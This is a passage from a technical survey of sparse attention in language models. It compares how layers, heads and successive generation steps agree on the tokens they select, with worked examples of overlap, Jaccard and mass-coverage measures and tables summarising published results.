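| 2,048 | 8,192 | 25% |

An overlap of 30% would be far above chance in the first row but only slightly above it in the last. The second row matches the average length of Deshmukh and colleagues' texts, but it applies only to the last query of a prompt. Averaged over all queries of such a prompt, including the early ones, where any two layers agree, random sets would overlap by about 36%.

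To correct for chance, subtract the chance level c from the overlap and divide by 1 − c, so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical sets. In Dai and colleagues' measurements with k = 2,048, the average Jaccard index over all pairs of layers fell from 0.39 at 8,192 tokens to 0.25 at 32,768. These values correspond to overlaps of about 0.56 and 0.40. After the correction, the overlaps are 0.41 and 0.36, so about two thirds of the fall in overlap comes from the lower chance level in the longer text.

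Random sets are a weak comparison, however, because all layers attend to sinks and recent text. At 8,192 tokens, Zan and colleagues found that the first few tokens and a window of recent ones held about 83% of the attention mass on average. A set of only those tokens, chosen without regard to the text's content, would have a coverage of at least 0.83. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that two layers retrieve the same distant passages.

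One shared sink adds only 1/256 to the overlap of two top-256 sets, but it can account for most of their coverage. Sharing the latest 64 tokens adds 64/256, or 0.25, to the overlap. A study of long contexts should therefore remove both sinks and recent tokens before choosing the top k, and report results with and without these tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose k = 5 and layer B gives a sink a weight of 0.60 and four other tokens weights of 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02. The remaining tokens share 0.05, with none above 0.005. The table shows two sets that layer A might have chosen.

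| Token | Layer B's weight | In B's own set | In set X | In set Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes |
| P | 0.20 | yes | yes | no |
| Q | 0.10 | yes | yes | no |
| R | 0.03 | yes | no | yes |
| S | 0.02 | yes | no | yes |
| T | 0.005 | no | yes | yes |
| U | 0.005 | no | yes | yes |

X and Y each share three of their five tokens with B's own set, so they have the same overlap and Jaccard index with it. However, B's own set receives 0.95 of B's attention mass, while X receives 0.91 and Y receives 0.66.

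| Measure | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Jaccard index | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Mass coverage | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Overlap without the sink | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mass coverage without the sink | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Norm-weighted coverage | 0.90 | 0.29 |

Without the sink, B's four remaining tokens hold 0.35. X captures 0.31 of that and Y only 0.06. Nearly all of Y's original coverage came from the sink, which by itself gives any set containing it 0.63 coverage.

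The last row keeps the sink but assumes that its value vector is a tenth as long as the others. Its norm-weighted value is then 0.06, and the results are close to those with the sink removed. Norm-weighting thus removes much of the sinks' effect without a rule for deciding which tokens are sinks. One drawback is that a short vector can still matter. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that predictions got worse when they shrank the first token's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B, because it points away from the other tokens' vectors and offsets part of their sum.

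Coverage also depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose layer A chose X because it gives T and U weights of 0.30 each, the sink 0.20, P 0.08, Q 0.06, and R and S 0.005 each. A's set holds 0.94 of A's attention mass and B's set holds 0.35 of it, so the coverage is 0.37. Layer A would lose most of its attention mass if it used B's tokens, although layer B could use A's with little loss.

### What a report of agreement must state

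- The model, the length of the texts, and which queries the study recorded.
- Whether the sets come from dense attention or from an indexer. Bai and colleagues compared indexers' selections, and Zan and colleagues describe their own sets in both ways.
- The rule for choosing k, and the share of attention mass that the chosen tokens hold.
- Whether each head has its own set. If not, whether the averaging came before or after the softmax.
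- Whether the ranking uses attention weights alone or also the value vectors.
- How the study treated sinks and recent tokens.
- The formula for agreement and, for mass coverage, its denominator and which layer supplied the tokens.
- The mean over queries, together with the minimum or another measure of spread.
- The chance level for the same k and the same queries.

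## Comparing the critical tokens of different layers

Two groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Deshmukh and colleagues found that nearby layers put their attention weight on the same tokens. Jo and colleagues found that the important tokens change so much with depth that a system should not settle on them in the early layers. Both findings can be right because the groups used different measures, numbers of tokens and texts. To compare such results, a researcher needs a matrix showing the agreement between every pair of layers.

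### Building the matrix

Start with one query. Let P be a table with a row for each earlier token and a column for each layer, holding the layer's attention weight for that token, averaged over its heads. With 100,000 tokens, 32 layers and 2 bytes per weight, P takes only 6.4 MB, so there is no need to trim it. Let B be a table of the same shape, with a 1 wherever the token is among the layer's k critical tokens and a 0 elsewhere. Two matrix products then compare all the layers at once:

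S = BᵀB and M = BᵀP

The entry of S in row a and column b is the number of critical tokens that layers a and b share, and dividing it by k gives the overlap. The corresponding entry of M is the attention mass that layer b gives to layer a's critical tokens. The diagonal entry of each column of M is the mass that a layer gives to its own critical tokens, and dividing the column by it gives the mass coverage.

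Half of the overlap matrix is enough because the matrix is symmetric. For coverage, only the half where layer a comes before layer b matters for reuse.

In a model with indexers, the recorded selections give B but not P. A layer with sparse attention gives no weight to tokens outside its own selection, so its weights would understate the attention mass on another layer's tokens. Researchers have to recompute the dense weights from that layer's queries and keys, as Zan and colleagues did for a small case study.

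The last step is to average over queries and texts. Deshmukh and colleagues averaged over the queries of each prompt first and then over prompts, so long prompts counted no more than short ones. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, and GLM-5, with 78 layers, has 3,003, of which only 77 are adjacent. Several studies nevertheless report mainly an average over adjacent pairs, which can hide much of the variation across layers.

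Suppose k = 4 and four layers choose the token sets {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E}, {A, F, G, H} and {A, F, G, I}. The overlap matrix is:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Layer 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Layer 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

There are two pairs of similar layers with a sharp break between them. The average overlap between adjacent layers is 0.58, which could be misread as each layer keeping somewhat more than half of the previous layer's tokens. If token A is a sink and the researcher removes it, the overlap is 0.67 within each pair and zero between the pairs.

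### Llama models with dense attention

Yang and colleagues argued early, in 2024, that layers agree on which tokens are critical. Their first illustration uses a 51-token prompt and marks the five tokens that the first head of each layer weighted most. The same tokens are marked in layer after layer. This is weak evidence, since five tokens out of 51 can easily be attention sinks and formatting, and the first head of one layer has no special relation to the first head of the next.

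Their main measurement used Llama-3-8B on 100 needle tests of 100,000 tokens, with the top 256 tokens of each layer. They describe the overlap between consecutive layers as high, but they give numbers only for layers further apart. When every later layer had to use the tokens chosen at layer 3, those tokens included on average less than 20% of the later layers' own top 256. Selecting tokens again at layer 13 raised the average to almost 40%.

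Even an overlap of 20%, or about 50 tokens, is far above chance, since random sets of this size would share less than one token, but it is still a minority of the set. In a 32-layer model, a layer that uses the selection from layer 13 can be 18 layers away from it, and one that uses the selection from layer 3 can be 28 layers away. These averages therefore mix near and distant pairs, and the overlap between neighbouring layers could be much higher.

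In Llama-3.1-8B, Deshmukh and colleagues found mass coverage above 0.98 for most pairs of nearby layers. The top 256 tokens of layer 16, for example, held 99% of the attention mass that layers 17 and 18 gave to their own top 256. The texts averaged only 2,300 tokens, however, so each set held about a ninth of the text, and the coverage figures also include attention sinks.

Jo and colleagues took the top 1% of tokens in each layer while the same model read its prompt. They report that adjacent layers shared a "moderate fraction" of these tokens and that the overlap fell quickly with the distance between layers. They present this as a heat map without an average for adjacent pairs, so it can't be compared with other figures. They were arguing against systems that permanently discard tokens after an early layer, and that argument depends on the agreement between distant layers. Deshmukh and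 colleagues instead wanted to reuse one layer's tokens in the next few layers, where agreement is highest.

### Both measures on the same layers

The LongCat study by Zan and colleagues best isolates the effect of the choice of measure, because it applied both overlap and coverage to the same data. The model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has 28 attention layers in 14 blocks, with two attention operations per block. They ran it with dense attention on 20 question-answering texts of 8,192 tokens and used the last 2,048 queries of each text. Adjacent layers shared 57.4% of their critical tokens, and one layer's critical tokens received 93.2% of the next layer's attention mass.

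If the budget is the 2,048 tokens that the paper uses throughout, two adjacent layers share about 1,176 tokens, and each selects about 872 that the other does not. The later layer gives at most 6.8% of its attention to the 872 tokens that only it selects, or less than 0.0001 per token on average. The two layers therefore select the same high-weight tokens and differ in many that have tiny weights.

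Both numbers make the layers look more similar than they are. The queries come from the last quarter of a short text, so random sets of 2,048 tokens would overlap by about 29%. Correcting for chance lowers the overlap from 57% to 40%. Coverage is high largely because the first few tokens and a window of recent ones hold about 83% of the attention. If the earlier layer's set captures nearly all of that, it captures about 10 of the remaining 17 percentage points, or 60% of the attention to the middle of the text.

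Zan and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared an indexer's selection with dense attention in a case study of one needle test. The test had about 6,000 tokens, including 77 other lines in the same format as the needle. In their sparse model, pairs of layers share one selection, which always includes the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024. For the tokens of the final question, they computed which tokens dense attention would have ranked highest.

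| Layer | Role | Overlap with the dense top 2,048 | Share of dense attention mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | selecting | 0.640 | 0.970 |
| 13 | reusing | 0.665 | 0.980 |
| 26 | selecting | 0.621 | 0.949 |
| 27 | reusing | 0.562 | 0.979 |

The selection missed more than a third of the tokens that dense attention ranked highest, yet it covered at least 95% of the attention mass. Layer 27 has the lowest overlap of the four layers but almost the highest coverage. Layers that reused a selection did about as well as layers that made one, partly because Zan and colleagues trained each indexer to predict the attention of both layers in its pair.

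At layer 26 in the case study, the indexer selected on average 58% of the tokens in the needle line, compared with 22% for all lines. It favoured the tokens of the key and the value over the surrounding words. A set can thus contain the important part of a passage while missing many of its tokens, and a missing comma lowers the overlap as much as a missing digit. The case study covers only one text, so it can't show how often the selection also misses the digits.

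### Models with indexers

Bai and colleagues compared the tokens selected by every pair of layers in a model with 30 billion parameters and 47 layers, which they had converted from GLM-4.7-Flash to DeepSeek Sparse Attention. According to their appendix, they used 768 samples of 200,000 tokens each, the longest context in any of these measurements, and each layer selected 2,048 tokens. Adjacent layers had overlaps of 0.7 to 1.0. Chance overlap is only about 0.01 for a query at the end of such a text, so neither a short text nor a large number of selected tokens explains the result.

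Dilbaz and colleagues also compared selections of 2,048 tokens, but in two larger models and on government reports. The Jaccard index between consecutive layers stayed near 0.42 in DeepSeek-V3.2 and near 0.26 in GLM-5 as the context grew from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. These averages correspond to overlaps of about 0.59 and 0.41, or slightly less.

Dilbaz and colleagues found that each layer of GLM-5 shares only about 845 of its 2,048 selected tokens with the next layer, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that adjacent layers "select nearly the same tokens". Their conclusion that a layer can often work with its neighbour's selection is a separate claim, which depends on accuracy rather than overlap.

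### The measurements side by side

The table lists the overlap expected by chance. For Deshmukh and colleagues and for Zan and colleagues, it is an average over the queries they used. For the others, it applies to a query at the end of the text. The last column corrects the measured overlap for chance, so 0 means the sets overlap no more than random sets would.

| Study and model | Texts | Tokens kept | Reported agreement | Chance overlap | Overlap corrected for chance |
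|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Needle tests, 100,000 tokens | 256 | Overlap with later layers under 0.20 for one early selection, almost 0.40 with a second at layer 13 | 0.003 | Under 0.20, almost 0.40 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions on documents, 2,300 tokens on average | 256 | Coverage above 0.98 for most nearby layers | 0.36 | No overlap reported |
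| Jo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts | Top 1% | "Moderate" overlap of adjacent layers, falling fast with distance | 0.01 | No figure given |
| Zan and colleagues, LongCat-Flash-Lite | Question answering, 8,192 tokens | 2,048 | Adjacent layers: overlap 0.57, coverage 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Bai and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter model | Calibration texts, 200,000 tokens | 2,048 | Adjacent layers: overlap 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
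| Dilbaz and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Government reports, 16,000 to 128,000 tokens | 2,048 | Consecutive layers: Jaccard 0.42, overlap about 0.59 | 0.13 to 0.02 | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| Dilbaz and colleagues, GLM-5 | Same | 2,048 | Consecutive layers: Jaccard 0.26, overlap about 0.41 | 0.13 to 0.02 | 0.33 to 0.40 |

The choice of measure accounts for most of the gap between the extremes, 0.26 and 0.98. An overlap of 0.57, as in LongCat-Flash-Lite, corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.40. With the same model, layers, texts and k, a paper could report 0.40, 0.57 or 0.93 depending on the measure. That range covers about three quarters of the gap between the extremes.

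The figure of 0.98 depends mostly on text length and k. A set that holds a ninth of the text is bound to contain most of the tokens any layer needs, so the result is weak evidence about a set of 256 tokens in a text of 100,000. Yang and colleagues found much lower values with those numbers on a closely related model, but they measured overlap rather than coverage and included distant layers. The two studies together don't show how far coverage between neighbouring Llama layers falls in a long text.

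The different overlap measures and text lengths explain much less of the difference between the two studies of indexers. The lowest overlap between adjacent layers in the 30-billion-parameter model, 0.7, converts to a Jaccard index of 0.54, which is still twice the average for GLM-5. Both studies kept 2,048 tokens. If anything, text length should have produced the opposite difference, because longer texts leave more tokens to disagree about and Bai and colleagues used the longer ones. Dilbaz and colleagues also saw almost no change over an eightfold increase in length. Length does seem to matter in some models, since Dai and colleagues found that agreement between layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, although the lower chance level accounted for much of the fall.

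The remaining possible explanations are the models and the texts, and both differed between the studies. GLM-5 has about 25 times as many parameters as the smaller model and 78 layers instead of 47, and its indexers came from a different training run. Dilbaz and colleagues used government reports, while Bai and colleagues used calibration data, apparently the instruction-tuning data from the rest of their paper. The texts could have affected the overlap in two ways, though both are guesses. Chat and agent data contain many repeated templates, which may make indexers in different layers more likely to select the same tokens. Also, if some of the 200,000-token samples join several shorter conversations, and each query can attend only to its own, many queries would have far fewer tokens to choose from, which would raise the overlap.

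The difference between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 is better evidence that models differ, because Dilbaz and colleagues used the same kind of text, the same k and the same measure for both. Their overlaps differ by about 0.18, while the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 30-billion-parameter model could be as small as 0.11. Differences between models could therefore be large enough to explain all of the remaining gap. Computing one more overlap matrix, either for the 30-billion-parameter model on the government reports or for GLM-5 on the calibration data, would settle the question.

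### The shape of the matrix

The studies are more consistent about the pattern of agreement between layers than about its values. Agreement is highest between adjacent layers and falls as layers get further apart. In LongCat-Flash-Lite, average coverage falls gradually, but the lowest coverage of any pair starts to drop noticeably once the layers are more than four apart. A group of six layers can therefore have good average coverage and still contain a pair with poor coverage.

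In Llama-3.1-8B, attention is flatter in the first layer than in later ones, so the cut-off between the 256th token and the next is close to arbitrary there. Deshmukh and colleagues always compute dense attention in this layer, and Yang and colleagues also run the first layers densely. The first layer is unusual because its input vectors contain no context yet, so a head there can match words but can't look for a passage that answers the question.

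After the first layers, neighboring layers tend to form blocks that agree on the critical tokens. In the matrix of Bai and colleagues, layers 3 to 5, 6 to 8, 17 to 30 and 31 to 36 each form a block with high overlap. Overlap drops faster across block borders than within blocks, and Bai and colleagues conclude that a few transition layers shift the attention substantially. The four-layer example above has the same structure. Because the blocks range from 3 to 14 layers, a fixed rule such as "reuse the selection for three layers" fits some parts of the network much better than others.

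The results of Yang and colleagues suggest a break in the Llama-3 models too. The average overlap they measured depended strongly on which layer made the second selection, with a clear peak at layers 11 and 13. A new block beginning there would produce such a peak, because a selection made just before the border serves the old block and not the new one. Layer 13 also gave the best task accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, but layer 7 was best for Llama-2-7B, so researchers can't assume that a break falls at the same layer in different model families.

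Early and late layers agree least. In the 30-billion-parameter model, their overlap was at most 0.4, which is 40 times the chance level, but shared recent text might account for all of it. An overlap of 0.4 is 819 tokens out of 2,048, so if every layer selects most of the latest 1,000 tokens, two layers can reach it without sharing a single distant token. The same is true of the average overlap of 0.41 between neighbouring layers of GLM-5. Such a large share for recent text is realistic, since LongCat reserves half of every layer's budget for the latest 1,024 tokens with no loss of quality. None of the figures in the table excludes sinks and recent tokens. For a study of long contexts, the most informative matrix would cover only tokens beyond the latest 1,000 or so, but the published ones don't.

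In some models, the last layers attend to similar tokens. Cao, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention across Multiple-context KV Cache*, first noticed this in attention maps of Qwen2.5-3B, where the last five layers highlighted tokens at nearly the same positions. They then tested it on blocks of text. For each block, they picked the token that drew the most consistent attention from later tokens and fitted a curve to that attention. They used these curves to rank the blocks within each layer, averaged each block's rank over all layers, and counted how often each layer ranked the block with the best average exceptionally high. The layers that did so most reliably were 32 to 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, 28 to 32 in Mistral-7B and 29 to 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

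This is evidence that the layers agree on one block per text, not on a set of critical tokens. The method also picks that block by averaging over all layers, which builds in some agreement. A token that draws steady attention from almost every later token behaves like a sink in the middle of the text, and Cao and colleagues label their example that way. The last layers may agree because they share sinks, and if so, we would learn little from their agreement about which passages the model uses.

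Separate evidence suggests that layers at different depths do different work. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave Gemma-2-9B short prompts in which an early sentence settles the meaning of a later word. One prompt mentions a fishing rod, then a bank, and then asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. Attention from the question to the word "bank" rose towards the middle layers and then fell. They found the same pattern with prompts about renamed capital cities and about the gender of people in various professions.

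They also blocked attention to the sentence containing the clue, five layers at a time. This lowered accuracy in roughly the first half of the network and made almost no difference in the second half. By about layer 20, the answer could already be read from the last token's vector. Plausibly, early layers add information about the fishing rod to "bank" and middle layers carry the result to the question, so the tokens that matter change with depth. The prompts had at most five distracting sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how this difference between depths plays out over 100,000 tokens.

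### Whether small changes between layers explain the agreement

A common explanation for the similarity of neighbouring layers is that a token's vector hardly changes from one layer to the next. Bai and colleagues mention this consistency when they review methods that share work between layers. As an argument, it needs three premises:

1. Small updates: what a layer adds to a token's vector is small compared with the vector.
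2. Similar matching: neighbouring layers compare queries with keys in similar ways, so that similar vectors get similar scores.
3. Stable ranking: small differences in scores leave the top k almost unchanged.

Jo and colleagues measured the size of the updates in Llama-3.1-8B. Their "drift" of layer l is the average over tokens of

‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

where h(l) is a token's vector on entering layer l. If a vector has length 10 and the layer moves it by 1, the drift is 0.1. Ten layers with a drift of 0.1 that push in unrelated directions would move the vector by about a third of its length, which fits a gradual loss of agreement with distance. The drift followed the same pattern across layers for a retrieval task and a summarisation task and at several text lengths, so it seems to be a property of the model. But it varied enough between layers that Jo and colleagues dropped tokens only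 in the half of the layers where it was lowest.

Deshmukh and colleagues measured how much attention changes a token's vector in each layer of the same model. Their score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vector before and after attention, so it is near zero when a layer barely changes the vector. The score was highest in layer 0 and fell sharply in the deeper layers. The updates are therefore small in this model's later layers but not in its first, which matches layer 0's odd position in the matrix.

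Both measurements treat the vector as a whole, so they may miss changes that matter. For example, a layer that adds a "river" feature to the vector for "bank" may change the vector's length and direction only a little. If the next layer's heads respond to that feature, the token's score can still change a lot.

The premise of similar matching is the weakest, and the argument can't do without it. Leaving out rotary encoding and normalisation, a head's score for an earlier token is x·Ny, where x is the vector of the current token, y is the vector of the earlier one, and N is the product of the head's query and key matrices. In the next layer the vectors have become x + u and y + v, and a head there has its own matrix N′. The difference between the two scores is

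x·(N′ − N)y + [u·N′y + x·N′v + u·N′v]

Small updates make the terms in brackets small but don't affect the first term, which depends only on how much the two heads' matrices differ. Two layers with unrelated matrices would rank the tokens in unrelated ways even if the vectors did not change. Nothing in the architecture makes the matrices of neighbouring layers similar, so any similarity must come from training.

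There is some sign that it has. Deshmukh and colleagues could match each head to a similar one in an earlier layer, and their system was least accurate when they paired heads by number instead. Averaging over heads also makes the layers look more alike. Oskin's census of Mistral-7B found nearly the same mix of attention to recent, repeated and distant tokens at every depth. Layers with the same mix of heads will have similar averages even if the heads attend for different reasons.

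The ranking of tokens is stable at the top of the list but not near the cut-off. Suppose that attention weights are inversely proportional to rank, so that the 2,000th token gets half the weight of the 1,000th. If one token's scaled score rises by 0.5, its weight grows by a factor of about 1.65 relative to the others, which is enough to move it from rank 3,300 to rank 2,000 and into a set of 2,048. The first few hundred tokens, which hold most of the mass, would stay in the set after a change of this size. Small differences in scores would therefore produce moderate overlap and high coverage, as Zan and colleagues found.

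The whole explanation also implies that equal small updates in every layer should make agreement fade smoothly with distance between layers, but Bai and colleagues found blocks with abrupt borders in the matrix. The explanation could still hold if the transition layers have unusually large drift. Jo and colleagues measured both drift and overlap in Llama-3.1-8B, so they had the data for this comparison, but they related drift to accuracy instead. Among the three models with indexers, those with more layers had less overlap between neighbouring layers: at least 0.7 for 47 layers, about 0.59 for 61 and about 0.41 for 78. One might expect the opposite if models with more layers change their vectors less in each one. Three models measured on two kinds of text are too few to refute that idea, but they don't support it.

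Small updates probably help neighbouring layers agree, but the published evidence doesn't show that they are the main cause. Shared sinks, shared recent text and a similar mix of heads in every layer would produce much of the same matrix even if the vectors changed a lot. A researcher could test this directly with only the recorded vectors and the model's weights, by applying layer 21's query and key matrices to the vectors that enter layer 20 and finding the top k tokens. If this set is close to layer 21's normal set, the update between the two layers hardly matters, and any remaining disagreement between them comes from their different matrices. If it is closer to layer 20's set, the update causes the change in attention. Repeating the test at the border of a block would show whether the abrupt changes come from the update or from the matrices.

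## Comparing heads and successive generation steps

Averaging attention over a layer's heads doesn't show whether the heads agree. A comparison within one generation step also can't show whether a layer still needs the same tokens at the next step.

### Head numbers mean nothing across layers

A layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by one output matrix. Swapping all the parameters of heads 5 and 9, along with the matching columns of that matrix, would leave the layer's output exactly the same for every text. Training therefore doesn't favor putting a particular kind of head at number 5, and nothing links head 5 of layer 20 to head 5 of layer 21. One might copy names from far back while the other attends to the previous word. Making the swap in one of these layers would change the overlap between the tokens that the two layers' head 5s retrieve, although the model would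 behave as before.

Comparing heads across layers first requires knowing which ones resemble each other. The overlap matrix shows this if it has a column for each head rather than each layer. Deshmukh and colleagues instead matched each later head to the earlier head with the highest mass coverage on a set of development questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each set of keys, and the system chooses tokens once per group of four, so two layers have 64 pairs of groups to compare instead of 1,024 pairs of heads.

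### Same number, one pooled set or matched heads

Deshmukh and colleagues then tested three ways of passing tokens from one layer to later ones in Llama-3.1-8B. A later head received the tokens of the head with the same number, a set pooled from all heads, or the tokens of the head that matched it best. They varied the share of tokens kept and measured accuracy on questions that combine several facts. Pairing heads by number gave the worst results. Pairing each head with its best match gave steady accuracy at every share, while the pooled set was less reliable when the share was small.

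A small pooled set can miss tokens that only one head uses, because the smaller the set, the more weight such a token needs in that head to be sure of being kept. Keeping 10% of a 3,000-token text leaves 300 places for 32 heads to share, so a token that receives a tenth of one head's attention can be left out.

On full benchmarks, the better choice depended on the task. The table gives scores with 10% of the tokens kept. AIME-24 has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, and the models wrote over 10,000 tokens per solution on average. LongBench mostly has long prompts and short answers.

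| How later layers get their tokens | AIME-24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME-24, Qwen3-8B | LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B | LongBench, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | 50.4 | 73.8 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| Matched heads | 47.9 | 70.4 | 45.0 | 44.6 |
| One pooled set | 41.3 | 65.8 | 45.7 | 45.0 |

Each AIME-24 score comes from 240 attempts, eight per problem. With matched heads, one model solved 16 more attempts than with the pooled set, and the other solved 11 more. Neither gap is convincing alone, but both favor matched heads. On LongBench the pooled set did slightly better. Long solutions may need separate sets because they give each head thousands of chances to miss a token, or because 10% of the text is very few tokens while the solution is still short.

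Jo and colleagues also favour separate sets, because the heads they plotted in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B rank tokens differently. But the plot has no measure of overlap, so it doesn't show how many tokens a shared set would leave out or how much weight those tokens carry.

### The case for one shared set

*Less Is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the group that built TidalDecode, reaches the opposite conclusion for reasoning models. It argues that the heads of a layer attend to largely the same tokens while a model works through a long solution. The main evidence is a plot of the roughly 4,000 highest-weight tokens for each of the 32 heads in layer 4 of Qwen3-8B, taken at the 20,000th generation step of a competition problem. Many positions are in this top set for most heads. Plots of the same layer at steps between 10,000 and 25,000, and on other problems, look similar.

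These plots are weak evidence about distant text. Yang and colleagues describe the region where the heads agree most as a window of the most recent tokens. Two heads that both selected the latest 1,000 tokens and picked their other 3,000 at random from the remaining 19,000 would still share about 1,470 of their 4,000 tokens, an overlap of 0.37. No number accompanies the plots, so readers can't tell whether the real heads overlap more than that.

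Their system, LessIsMore, builds the shared set as follows:

1. It reserves a quarter of the places for the most recent tokens, and four more for sinks at the start of the text.
2. In a selecting layer, each head computes dense attention and proposes its highest-scoring older tokens, as many as there are places left.
3. The system merges the proposals of all heads into one ranked list and keeps the top of it.
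4. Every head in the following layers attends only to this list and the recent tokens, until another layer selects again.

When the final list has 2,000 places, 500 go to recent tokens and the other 1,500 are filled from the choices of 32 heads. Each head picks 1,500 tokens, so there can be up to 48,000 candidates. If no two heads picked the same token, only about 47 of each head's choices would make the list on average. The method can therefore work only if the heads' choices overlap a good deal or if most of them don't matter.

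The results suggest that at least one of these is true. On AIME-24 with 2,000 places, Qwen3-8B solved 73.8% of attempts with LessIsMore, 74.5% with dense attention, and 53.3% with TidalDecode, which selects tokens separately for each head. In needle tests of 100,000 tokens, a version of Llama-3-8B trained for long contexts found every needle using LessIsMore with only 64 places, and 92% using TidalDecode. To enter a list of about 50 older tokens, a needle must rank high for the heads that matter, so sharing didn't crowd out the retrieved fact in this simple test.

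The comparison with TidalDecode doesn't show that pooling is better than well-chosen separate sets, though. In the separate scheme that Yang and colleagues tested, each head in a later layer reuses the tokens chosen by the head with the same number in the selecting layer, the arrangement that did worst for Deshmukh and colleagues. This may explain why the separate sets did worse than pooling. In Yang and colleagues' own measurements, separate sets captured about as much attention mass as the pooled one when every layer made its own selection, and fell well behind only when layer 2 selected for all later layers. LessIsMore also reserves places for recent tokens. On one competition problem, pooling without that reserve captured more attention mass than TidalDecode but led to a wrong answer. The model solved the problem when a quarter, half or three quarters of the places went to recent tokens.

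Deshmukh and colleagues reran LessIsMore and found large losses on AIME-24. It scored 36.3% against 50.4% for dense attention in one model, and 60.8% against 73.8% in the other. The difference in budget probably explains much of this. They allowed 10% of the current text, or 500 tokens at a length of 5,000, whereas Yang and colleagues allowed at least 2,000 from the start. A shared set seems to be enough when it is large, but matched heads seem safer when it is small.

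### When one head finds what the others miss

Both kinds of pooling favor tokens that many heads attend to, but retrieval heads are few. *Evolving Sparsity* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) plots individual heads of a long-context Llama-3-8B after hiding the sinks and the nearby text. Head 30 of layer 15, with a retrieval score of 0.92, attended to the key tokens. Head 21 of the same layer and head 27 of layer 16, with scores of 0.04 and 0.02, attended elsewhere.

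The EvoSparse paper calls what these other heads attend to irrelevant noise, and its system passes the retrieval heads' tokens on to them. A fact found by one head therefore stays available to the whole layer and to later layers, which a pooled average doesn't guarantee. It is less clear whether the other heads need the fact. A head that tracks punctuation, for example, would correctly ignore the needle. The plots compare only three heads, so they show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

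Recording a separate set of tokens for each head is the best way to study which passages a model uses. Researchers can then exclude sinks and recent tokens and measure how much of each head's remaining attention falls on a set pooled across heads. If a layer's average is high but one head is near zero, that head is probably a retrieval head whose tokens the pooled set leaves out.

### How much of a selection survives one step

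In April 2026, Cheng and colleagues at NVIDIA published the most detailed measurement of agreement between generation steps. They used their recording of DeepSeek-V3.2's 2,025-token answer to a 68,665-token prompt made from the files of a software project. For nine of the 61 layers, they compared the 2,048 tokens an indexer selected at each step with those it had selected one step earlier.

| Layers | Average share of the selection kept from the previous step |
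|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 to 2% |
| 20, 21, 22, 40, 41, 42 and 60 | 35 to 50% |
| Random selections of the same size | 2.9% |

The overlap averages about 44% across layers 20 to 60, so a layer in this range typically keeps about 900 tokens and replaces about 1,150 each time the model writes a token. The overlap reaches about 60% in some stretches of the answer. Correcting for chance lowers the average only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42, because the text is so long.

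A layer's selection seems to overlap more with the next layer's at the same step than with its own selection one token earlier. The measurements by Dilbaz and colleagues correspond to an overlap of about 0.59 between consecutive layers of the same model. This comparison is tentative because the two studies used different texts.

In layers 0 and 1, successive steps share only about 30 selected tokens, while two random selections would share about 59. The two layers therefore don't select a block of recent tokens longer than about 30, because almost all of such a block would be selected again at the next step. The overlap may be low because the query in layer 0 depends only on the current token. If the indexer looks for earlier copies of that token, a step at "return" and a step at "self" will select different positions.

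An overlap of 0.44 between neighbouring steps does not show how long tokens stay selected. The same 900 tokens might stay selected throughout the answer while the others change at every step, or all the tokens might be replaced gradually, so that none of the original ones remain after 50 steps. To tell these cases apart, a researcher can build the overlap matrix for one layer with a column for each generation step, then average the overlap over pairs that are 2, 10 or 500 steps apart to see how fast it falls. The table of selections needed to compute the matrix takes only 18 MB per layer for the whole NVIDIA run, at one bit per entry. As with neighbouring layers, the mass coverage between steps could be far higher than 0.44.

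### Raw and shifted overlap

The overlaps in the table are raw, meaning Cheng and colleagues compared the selected positions directly. They also describe a shifted overlap, computed after moving every position in the earlier selection forward by one. This shift accounts for selections that move with the query, which advances one position at each step.

Suppose the model is at position 1,000 and a layer selects positions 0, 400, 700 and 990. At position 1,001 it selects 0, 400, 701 and 991. Positions 0 and 400 appear in both sets, so the raw overlap is 0.5. Shifting the earlier set forward by one gives 1, 401, 701 and 991, which also shares two positions with the new set, so the shifted overlap is 0.5 too. Each measure misses half of the new set, even though every position in it either stayed fixed or moved forward by one. Counting a position as predicted when it appears in either the original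 or the shifted set gives 1.0.

Rotary encoding is one reason for selections to move along with the query. It makes the score depend on the distance between query and key as well as on their content. To isolate this effect, Cheng and colleagues gave all tokens the same content, which leaves

g(Δ) = 2 Σᵢ cos(Δ · θᵢ)

where Δ is the distance and θᵢ is the turning rate of pair i, with 32 pairs in the part of the indexer's vectors that carries position. The function g has its highest peak at distance 0 and smaller peaks wherever many of the cosines line up. Since g depends only on distance, the best distances are the same at every step. If one of them is 300, the query at position 1,000 selects position 700 and the query at 1,001 selects 701.

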